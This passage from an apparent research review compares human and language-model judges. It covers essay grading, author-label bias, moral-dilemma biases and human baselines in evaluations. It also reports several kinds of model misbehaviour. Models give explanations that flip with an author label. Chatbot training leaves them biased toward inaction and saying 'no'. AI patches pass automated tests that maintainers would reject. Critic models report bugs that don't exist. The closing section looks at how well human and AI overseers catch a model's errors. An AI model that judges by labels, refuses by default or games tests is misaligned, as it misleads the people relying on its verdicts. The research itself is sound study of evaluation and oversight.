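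Marks squeezed into too narrow a range are harder to correct than marks that are too low on average. Corsi and colleagues found that adding 3.9 points to all of Claude Opus 4.6's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. When they also stretched the marks to match the spread of human marks, the error rose to 7.6, because stretching enlarged the model's mistakes too.

Calibration changes a model's scores after it has given them, whereas training changes how a person grades. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) prepared models and people more equally. They gave seven models the official scoring guide for an American exam in Chinese, along with sample answers at several score levels, and compared them with two experienced graders of that exam. The models now differed less in average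 severity than the two people did. But they disagreed more about which students were better, so a score averaged over two models was less reliable than one averaged over two people (0.71 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). This supports the distinction between lacking a standard, which preparation can fix, and judging the writing differently, which preparation may not change. The study had only 30 students and two human graders, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

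Newer models can mark well even without sample answers. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the exams that British students take at 16. Two examiners marked each answer, and the models were given a one-line instruction and the mark scheme. In English, the best model's agreement score with the examiners was 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the examiners themselves. In maths and science, the best models also agreed with the examiners slightly more than the examiners agreed with each other.

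A model can beat that standard without being an exceptional grader. The calculation used for the repeated reasoning problems implies that a perfect grader would agree with each examiner at about 0.81 (√0.65), if the examiners' errors are independent and their agreement behaves like a correlation. The English result is also based on eight questions and a model chosen after the scores were known, and all three researchers work for Medly AI, the company that ran the mock exams. The models still differed in harshness on the English essays, so they still need calibration.

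None of these studies tested people who had only the scoring guide, so nobody can say how much of the trained graders' advantage came from their training.

### When the context changes

Models are sometimes steadier than people when the context of a task changes. Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, used answers from 187 science teachers who had watched three classroom videos and described, for each one, the students' ideas and how the teacher responded to them. GPT-4, three trained human graders and an older machine-learning program trained on human scores marked each answer as adequate or not. GPT-4's prompt contained the scoring guide and three marked examples.

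The severity of the human graders, GPT-4 and the older program changed little between videos when they scored what teachers had written about the students' ideas. Scoring the descriptions of the teacher's response took more interpretation, and on that task the human graders' severity varied more between videos than that of GPT-4 or the older program.

But this variation was tiny compared with the differences in overall severity. GPT-4 was by far the most lenient grader. On the harder task, it was almost 5.9 logits more lenient than two of the people, which makes its odds of accepting a given answer roughly 350 times theirs. The older program was slightly stricter than the people. GPT-4 was steady across videos partly because it accepted nearly everything. Its three examples did not bring its severity into line with the human graders', although samples seem to have done this in the Chinese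 exam. The models were strict on Sunkavalli's English essays, whereas GPT-4 was lenient here, which suggests that a model's severity has to be measured again for each task.

### Choosing the better of two essays

Comparative judgement avoids the problem of severity by asking for no scores at all. A judge reads two essays and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In the terms of the Rasch model, a strict judge subtracts the same amount from both essays:

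(ability A − severity) − (ability B − severity) = ability A − ability B

No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 British secondary schools. Teachers made 133,983 choices between two pieces, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them. Half of the disagreements were over pairs no more than 15 points apart on a scale from about 300 to 700, a gap small enough that either choice is defensible. Only 324 were over pairs more than 80 points apart.

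No More Marking, which sells this service, describes 83% as similar to the usual agreement between people. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that the AI agreed with 81% of teachers' choices in an earlier trial, while teachers in a previous assessment had agreed with each other 87% of the time. The company also attributes all the very large disagreements to human error, but its own staff made that judgement, apparently knowing which choice was the AI's.

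Comparative judgement seems to help models in particular. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that when a model scored essays one at a time, its scores correlated at only 0.5 with the same students' results on another assessment. Comparative judgement by people routinely gives more than 0.7, and the company reports similarly high figures for AI judges. In an assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds, schools that chose AI judges and schools that chose only teachers had the same average score, 493. Scores were less spread out in the AI-judged schools, with a standard deviation of 39 compared with 46 in the teacher-judged schools. This could be the same narrowing that Corsi and colleagues saw, or the two groups of schools may have had different students.

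Comparing essays adds a new source of error, the order in which they appear. In an early test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, No More Marking found that swapping two stories changed 23% of the model's choices. The company contrasts this with its human judges, who chose the essay on the left 51% of the time in 37 million decisions. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 51% is a net figure, like the one in the housing tests. Order could have changed many of the judges' choices if the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. A matched test would show people each pair in both orders. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) explains that the company has since dealt with inconsistent choices by having models judge each piece many times, which falling prices have made affordable.

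Comparative judgement removes the effect of a judge's severity on the ranking, but somebody still has to set the pass mark, and whether their standard is strict or lenient matters as much as before.

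## Judges shown the same text with one feature changed

Comparative judgement removes the effect of a judge's severity, but it can't remove a bias that affects only one of the two texts. A judge who thinks less of an essay because a computer wrote it is less likely to choose it. Attribution bias is a change in judgement caused only by the author's name on a text. Researchers can measure it the way the résumé studies measured discrimination, by keeping the text the same and changing the name.

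Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, ran this test on 556 people and 13 language models. Both groups favoured texts with a human author's name on them, and the models' bias was about 2.5 times as large. The result supports the common claim that language models share human biases and amplify them.

### One story in thirty styles

The texts came from *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same story 99 times. A man quarrels with another passenger on a crowded bus, and later a friend gives him advice about his clothes. Haverals and Martin picked 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a science fiction story and one in Cockney dialect. GPT-4 wrote a competing version of each, working from Queneau's plainest version and a one-line instruction.

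Judges read the name of a style and two versions of the story, then chose the version that fitted the style better. The versions had no author labels, true labels, or swapped labels, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name in the swapped condition. Each person compared five pairs in only one of these conditions. Each model judged all 30 pairs three times in every condition. The table shows how often people and models chose GPT-4's version.

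| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Attribution bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The attribution bias is the rate with swapped labels minus the rate with true labels, which is 13.7 percentage points for people (61.5 − 47.8) and 34.3 for models (64.1 − 29.8). People chose whichever text had the human label about 57% of the time and models about 67%, compared with 50% for a judge who ignored the labels. The texts were the same in every condition, so their quality can't explain the difference.

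Following a label can be reasonable. A judge who can't decide between two texts, and believes people usually write better sonnets than computers, has some reason to pick the one labelled as a person's. Here the label was a poor clue, since judges who saw no labels liked GPT-4's versions at least as much as Queneau's, but a judge looking at a single pair couldn't know that.

### How much of the effect came from the wording

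The labels shown to the models were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Because these compare a famous writer with a commercial product, some of the effect could come from Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on models with other labels, and once more with the temperature set to zero to remove random variation from the answers.

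| Labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Attribution bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "Written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| The same neutral labels, temperature zero | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |

The effects with the new labels go in the same direction as the original one, and the last row shows that random variation in the models' answers didn't cause them. Haverals and Martin describe these effects as comparable to the original, but the neutral labels produced an effect a third smaller, which suggests that the names and the wording of the original labels contributed a good deal.

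This makes the figure of 2.5 uncertain, because no people saw the neutral labels. With those labels, the models' bias would have been only 1.7 times as large as people's if people's bias had stayed at 13.7 points, but still 2.5 times as large if people's bias had also fallen by a third. Queneau's name probably meant more to the models than to the participants, because the models' training data likely included the book or discussions of it, while 69% of the participants said they were unfamiliar with it.

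The two groups may not have seen the same labels. The paper's methods section gives one wording for both groups, but its description of the participants' screen gives the human label as "Original Queneau (transl. Wright)". That label doesn't mention that a human wrote the text.

### Models as judges of one another

In a second study, Haverals and Martin added GPT-4 to the 13 judges and had each of the 14 models write its own version of all 30 styles. Every model then judged every version against Queneau's. The judges chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The difference between the last two figures, the attribution bias, was 25.8 points, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing in particular.

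Each model judged the same pair with true and with swapped labels, so the two verdicts can be compared. The model changed its choice in 1,899 of 5,846 cases, or 32.5%. This is a gross measure, like the one in the housing tests, while the 25.8 points are a net measure. Together they imply that the model chose the text labelled human both times in about 29% of cases, and the text labelled AI both times in about 3%. In the remaining two thirds, it chose the same text both times.

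The bias also varied widely between models. Cohere's Command R had a bias of 54.8 points, more than twice the average. Across the 196 combinations of judge and writer, the bias ranged from −6.7 to 70 points, though each combination involved only 30 pairs of texts.

The models had to explain each choice, and their explanations often changed with the labels. Queneau's science fiction version is full of invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". Claude Sonnet 4 praised these words when the text had the human label and called them excessive when it had the AI label. Two people tried out a coding scheme on 98 cases, and Haverals and Martin then had three language models code all the explanations. When a model's two explanations both cited vocabulary or spelling, the explanations favoured opposite texts 31% of the time, compared with 9% when both cited clarity.

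The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they are evidence of how a model justifies a verdict but only weak evidence of how it reached one. People gave no explanations, so it is unknown whether theirs would have changed as much.

One of the styles is the lipogram, which avoids a particular letter, here "e", so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. Wright's translation follows it, and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 answers with true labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels. People chose it less often with swapped labels (6 of 33 answers) than with true labels (12 of 31).

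Haverals and Martin conclude that people held to the rule regardless of the labels, but the numbers are too small to support that. The change in people's choices isn't statistically significant, and more than a third of the people shown true labels still picked the version that broke the rule. The models also had more reason than people to rely on the labels, because the way they split up text makes single letters hard for them to check.

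### Thirteen models and 556 people

The 3,488 model answers in the first study came from only 13 models. Repeated calls to one model aren't separate participants, because the answers tend to be the same. Haverals and Martin scored a model's three answers to a question as 1 if they all matched and as 0.33 if they didn't. The average was 0.78, so all three answers matched about two thirds of the time.

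A more cautious analysis treats each model as one participant. The paper gives each model's effect as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages. The 13 models average about 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92 based on the differences between them. People's effect was 0.28, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.37. The models' effect is therefore still clearly larger than people's, at least for models like these and with the original labels.

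Each of the 13 models had a larger effect than the human average, with values from 0.40 to 1.50. Some people may still have been more biased than some models, since individual readers may differ widely, as employers did in the résumé studies. The study can't measure any one person's bias because each participant saw only one condition.

Random answers could also make people look less biased than they are. Suppose 40% of people's choices were effectively coin tosses, because the style was unfamiliar or the participant was tired. If the other 60% showed a bias of 23 points, about the same as the models' bias with neutral labels, the overall bias would be about 14 points (0.6 × 23), almost exactly the human result. There is no evidence that so many choices were random, and the researchers excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. But they didn't measure how consistent each person's choices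 were, for example by asking some participants to judge the same pair twice, so they can't rule out a smaller effect.

The models are also old. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, when the model with the largest effect, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, was already dated. Haverals and Martin suggest that the bias is intrinsic to language models built on the transformer, the standard design. Results from thirteen models with such different effects can't establish that, and the study has no data on the models of late 2026.

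### Planted flaws and typing errors

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues asked human and LLM judges which of two answers to the same question was better. They then added a factual error, gendered content, fake references or decorative formatting to one of the answers and collected verdicts on the new pair.

The measure was the share of verdicts that moved towards the altered answer. Suppose judges prefer answer A on 60 questions, and 15 of those verdicts switch to answer B once fake references are added to B. The rate is 25%. This measure doesn't require knowing which answer was better, because the fake references added nothing of value and should not have changed any verdict.

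Gendered content hardly swayed people, but they overlooked many factual errors and favoured attractive formatting. The LLM judges had all of these weaknesses to varying degrees, and the researchers could get some of them to prefer a worse answer by adding fake references and formatting to it. Whether people or models judged better depended on the flaw. The study used models from 2024 and earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about current judges.

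Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, used a similar measure with newer models and a more harmless change. They paired each of 3,822 short texts about two people with a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. An LLM judge decided whether the text pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typing errors or informal spelling, or removed punctuation, and asked again. The flip rate is the share of texts on which the judge changed its answer.

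At a realistic level of spelling errors, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on about 2% of texts, and Gemma-4-12B, a small model from June 2026, on 0.7% to 1.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, did so on 4% to 12%. Most changes went from "neither" to one of the two people, so messy spelling made the judges find more stereotypes. Ryu and colleagues didn't test people, who might also misread a badly spelled text. Because susceptibility differed several-fold between models, any single figure for "models" is hard to interpret.

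### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

The best-known evidence for amplification comes from moral dilemmas. Most people judge harm that someone causes by acting more severely than equal harm that someone allows by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

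A second study, the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, included 474 people and found another bias that they didn't share. Most of the models tended to answer "no" whatever the question, with GPT-4o the exception. A model that answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" has advised silence in the first case and reporting in the second.

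A third study gave everyday dilemmas to 491 people and to the models. 404 Media reports that the researchers based these dilemmas on posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases, but Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the participants showed neither. If so, "amplified" is the wrong word for these dilemmas, because the participants had no bias to amplify.

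A respondent who says "no" to killing an injured deer may want the deer to live, may prefer not to interfere, or may just tend to say "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) separate the first two possibilities by writing each dilemma in two forms. In one, a friend will kill the deer only if the respondent asks, and in the other, the friend will kill it unless the respondent intervenes.

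| "Will you have your friend kill it?" | "Will you stop your friend?" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Wants the deer killed |
| No | Yes | Wants the deer left alive |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

Lee and colleagues gave 218 such pairs to eight models. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. Gemini also had the highest rate of action bias, at 23%, which makes its low figure less impressive. In each of the three model families they compared, the larger model had less omission bias. Llama's rate fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion.

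These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the dilemmas. They kept only those on which a model gave conflicting answers when responding as a follower of different moral philosophies. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on the dilemmas they kept and about 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones.

The design also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both forms of a dilemma. Cheung's team found that most models tend to say "no", which may explain some of the omission bias that Lee and colleagues measured. A question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help, because a respondent who prefers inaction would have to say "yes".

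Lee and colleagues tested no people, so their study can't confirm that models have more omission bias than people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered, with the original wording, options and rating scale. The protocols differed slightly because the researchers told a model to choose an option anyway when it replied that it had no moral preferences.

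Small changes in format can affect a model's answers, so identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between people and models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their moral judgements when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models match people on such tasks don't hold up. A test that gives models only one version of a dilemma may be measuring their preference for a label.

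### Wording that moves people

Survey researchers have studied such effects in people for decades. For example, people tend to agree with a leading question and are more likely to pick an option near the top of a written list. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five such effects. They made 2,578 pairs, each with a question from an American opinion survey and an altered version of it, and asked each model every question 50 times.

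Suppose a model answers 20 times out of 50 that the country is more united than before, and 30 times out of 50 when the question begins "Wouldn't you agree that". The shift is 10 answers, in the same direction as people's. Tjuatja and colleagues averaged these shifts over all the questions for each effect and checked whether the average differed from zero.

On at least one of the five effects, each of the nine models either didn't shift or shifted significantly in the opposite direction from people. The models also changed their answers when the researchers added typing errors or scrambled the letters inside words, which earlier research suggests people mostly ignore. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but these errors still changed its answers on the questions for three of the five effects. People who are sure of their opinions are usually less swayed by wording, but seven of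 the nine models showed no such relationship.

These results count against a general rule that models have the same biases as people, only stronger. But Tjuatja and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to people. They took the human effects from earlier studies of other questions, so they could compare only the direction of a shift and couldn't have detected amplification where the directions matched. The models tested are also from 2023 or earlier.

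The hiring experiments are another exception, since most of the models that Gao's team tested didn't share employers' preference for White-sounding names.

People readily judge a stranger's character from their face, and *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models do the same. The effect was larger in the models than in people for judgements of competence, where comparable human data existed. It also appeared when the models gave ratings on a nine-point scale, so having to choose between two options didn't fully explain it. However, the researchers had told the models to rely on their instincts when unsure, and they want others to repeat the test without that instruction.

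Models therefore share some human biases, and several of these are stronger in models. But models also lack some human biases and have others that humans don't, so a researcher can't predict a model's bias by scaling up the human one.

### Human text or preference training

Haverals and Martin suggest two reasons why models might favour human authors. First, people have written many unflattering things about computer-generated art, and models may have picked up that attitude from their training text. Second, developers use preference training to reward models for answers that people like, which may teach models to treat human judgement, and by extension human work, as the standard.

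The two explanations predict different results for base models, which have learned only to continue text and haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot. A base model should already have the bias if it comes from human text, but only the chatbot should have it if it comes from preference training. Haverals and Martin didn't test base models, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

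For moral dilemmas, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning for use as a chatbot. They found some evidence that this training produces both the preference for inaction and the tendency to say "no". Developers want chatbots to be cautious, and refusing or advising against action is often the safer answer. On this account, the models' omission bias resembles the human one but comes from fine-tuning rather than from human writing. That would also explain why the models showed the bias in everyday dilemmas where the human participants didn't.

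The survey questions gave nearly the opposite result. Llama 2's base models were generally more likely than its chat models to change their answers when the wording changed in ways that sway people, especially with leading questions. The chat models reacted more to typing errors. In 23 of the 29 cases where an error significantly affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat version. Further training seems to have weakened some human-like effects while making the models more sensitive to changes that people would ignore.

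So preference training can add a bias or reduce one, and a finding about moral advice may not apply to author labels. The models Haverals and Martin tested probably learned from much the same internet text, yet the strongest effect was almost four times the weakest, which suggests that human text isn't the whole explanation. Differences in later training could be responsible, but so could differences in ability, since a model that is worse at judging style may rely more on the label.

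## Human baselines in AI evaluation and oversight

An inaccurate human baseline can affect what governments and companies believe about a whole AI system, whereas a biased judge or a strict grader affects individual texts and marks. Claims that a model is "superhuman", or that it matches experts at a dangerous task, depend as much on the people who took the test as on the model.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They drew on measurement theory and earlier research into AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, running and reporting baselines, then turned it into a checklist and applied it to all 115. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to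 measure differences between people and models reliably.

Human baselines often include too few people. Suppose a model scores 75% on a test, people average 70%, and individual scores typically vary by 15 points around that average. Evaluators would need to test about 70 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 10 people, they would detect it less than one time in five, and they can mistake a missed difference for equal performance, as in the translation studies.

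Poor documentation is easier to fix but just as widespread. Kang and colleagues found a stated time limit for only one of the 49 visual benchmarks with a human baseline that they audited.

### Reporting standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. These tests inform decisions about safeguards and release. The team consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, and defined two levels of credit for each item a developer reports.

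| | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | Margins of error, and any differences between the human test and the model's |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, and time spent on a typical question |
| If there is no human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Supporting details, and the main uncertainties in the comparison |

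A developer may have good reasons to leave out a human baseline. Export controls can make it hard to recruit participants for a test of sensitive knowledge, and experts are no longer an informative comparison if earlier models already far outperform them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest instead asking a panel of specialists what score would be worrying, or comparing the model with a more capable one. They warn that a series of comparisons with other models can hide a dangerous level of ability, because those models keep improving too.

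A sample text about an imaginary model shows why margins of error matter. In it, fifteen experts average 62% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 72.3%), and the model scores 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%). The intervals overlap slightly, but the 14.7-point gap is still statistically significant (p is about 0.01). Narrowing the experts' interval to 5 points either way would take about 60 experts.

Unmotivated or rushed participants produce a human baseline that is too low, which makes a model look more impressive in an advertisement and, in a safety test, more dangerous than it is. Companies therefore gain from a weak baseline when they want to sell a model and from a strong one when they want to show that it is safe. In both cases, this is a good reason to publish the conditions participants worked under.

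The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could run a poor baseline, describe it honestly and still get full credit.

Government guidance from 2026 is much less specific about human baselines. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators. It recommends statistically robust human baselines where the aim is to compare AI with alternatives, but sets no sample size.

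The guidance is more useful on what to keep the same. Evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompt to find out the most each model can do. Lampinen's grammar experiment supports varying the prompt, because two example sentences helped the model far more than the instructions one would give a person.

### Ordinary adults or the best expert

Evaluators also disagree about which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. This sample suits broad questions, such as how a system's memory or reasoning compares with the general population's, but it would be of little use for a virology test, where most adults would be guessing.

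*TasteVal* (2026), at the other extreme, measures how good AI systems are at deciding which experiments to run. Its human baseline comes from 24 researchers with direct experience of their tasks, including some who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review of it. People and models then had the same computing budget and time limit, and both used Opus 4.8 to write their code. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

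This protocol separates judgement from programming skill, because everybody has the same programmer. The reading time also gives people a fairer chance than most baselines do.

At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so luck will inflate the baseline. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two attempts will average about 5.6 points above the mean. The model should therefore also be scored on the better of two attempts, or the comparison should use the experts' average.

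### How long a task takes a person

The most closely watched human baseline in AI evaluation records how long people take to complete tasks, rather than how well they score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses these times to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes skilled people two hours, however long the model itself needs.

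Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with about 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. The team fitted this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 67% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 33% chance at a four-hour task.

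METR's human participants were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the main set of tasks, they worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. However, participants could use AI on the seven eight-hour research tasks, which may have raised the standard. METR used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks without usable human times, it estimated how long a person would need.

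METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, one in eight, and two give up. The task's length is the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(2 × 8), or four hours. If the other two would each have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean for all four would be eight. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes models look less capable.

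Failures were excluded because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task with better prospects, and such failures reveal little about the task. The same incentive affects any time horizon calculated for people. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, yet by the method used for models, their horizon was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, so a two-hour horizon for a model does not establish that it outperforms these people when they are trying their best.

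Another bias works in the opposite direction, because the people were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and needed time to get familiar with it. In a test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If that range held everywhere, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The comparison covers only four problems, and the contractor's solution to one of them was not good enough to use.

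The models' success rates on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. But the contractors struggled because they often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. One simple job, adding comments to ten files, took maintainers under five minutes, but the models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts.

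METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It also cautions that the human times probably overestimate how long experts take in their daily work.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that taking failed human attempts into account raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of two hours could correspond to anything from about 50 minutes to more than four and a half hours.

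The speed of progress was much less sensitive, and the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Under the formula, doubling every human time also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth from one model to the next stays the same. The growth rate would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

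The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A possible reason is that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so two tasks could take the same time even if one was harder.

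Long tasks are now the main problem for human baselines. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May 2026 its researchers considered any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. As models improve, evaluators will have to base human baselines more on estimates of how long tasks take people than on measurements of human performance.

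### Code that passes the tests

An automated grader can rate a model higher than people would. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its patch (a proposed change to the code) passes the project's tests. METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review 296 patches written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

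The reviewers also assessed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. This is a human baseline for the review. Without it, a reader might assume that good human work would get 100%. METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the automated grader's scores were 24 points higher than the maintainers' on average. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem at all. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only one of 27 problems.

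The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The baseline, 68% of 47 patches, also has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the adjusted score for the model with 34% approval could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The study also doesn't compare models with programmers on equal terms, because programmers usually revise a patch after feedback, while each model had one attempt. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the faults, and newer models may have fewer of them.

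These results are a good reason to check an automated grader against qualified people, as both McCaslin's team and the international guidance recommend. But the outcome of that check depends on which people grade. When Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to METR's own coding problems, the scores of different maintainers correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, and those of contractors at only 0.50 to 0.60. An automated grader that agrees with contractors at 0.6 may therefore look as good as a person but be much worse than an expert.

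In OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test based on work from 44 occupations, experienced professionals chose the better of two pieces of work without knowing which was a model's. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. A leave-one-out comparison, like those used for annotators, would show whether the grader could replace any of these experts.

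Models also seem to be weaker judges where no test can settle the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations from November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models in these evaluations were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

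### People and models as overseers

Researchers can test human and AI overseers by giving them the same work to check, such as code. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI had contractors plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They compared paid human reviewers with critic models trained to find faults. The critics caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

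In the same year, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested how well people and language models judge debates. Two language models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story, and the judge had to choose an answer without reading the whole story. Reading a debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both kinds of judge, from 60% to 88% for people and from 48% to 76% for models.

METR's review of AI patches is closer to real work than experiments with planted bugs, because its reviewers knew the projects well and looked at mistakes that models actually make. Planting a bug lets researchers know where it is, but the bug may be easier or harder to find than a model's own mistakes.

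An overseer's accuracy doesn't show how much a second opinion is worth. This also depends on whether the overseer fails on the same items as the model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 10% wrong, and a reviewer answering the same questions gets 20% wrong. If the model's error rate is e1, the reviewer's is e2, and the correlation between their errors is r, then

share both get wrong = e1 × e2 + r × √(e1 × (1 − e1) × e2 × (1 − e2))

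With these error rates, the square root is 0.12. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of the questions (0.1 × 0.2). If the correlation is 0.4, both are wrong on 6.8% (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12).

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 768 |
| Only the model wrong | 80 | 32 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 180 | 132 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 68 |

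The reviewer is right 80% of the time in both columns, but catches 80 of the model's 100 errors in the first column and only 32 in the second. The second column also looks more reassuring to an outside observer, because the reviewer and the model agree on 84% of the questions rather than 74%.

A correlation of 0.4 is plausible. Here it corresponds to an error consistency (kappa) of about 0.37, which is close to the highest values between models and groups of people on visual questions, but above the value for DeepSeek-R1 and an average person on the explanation problems.

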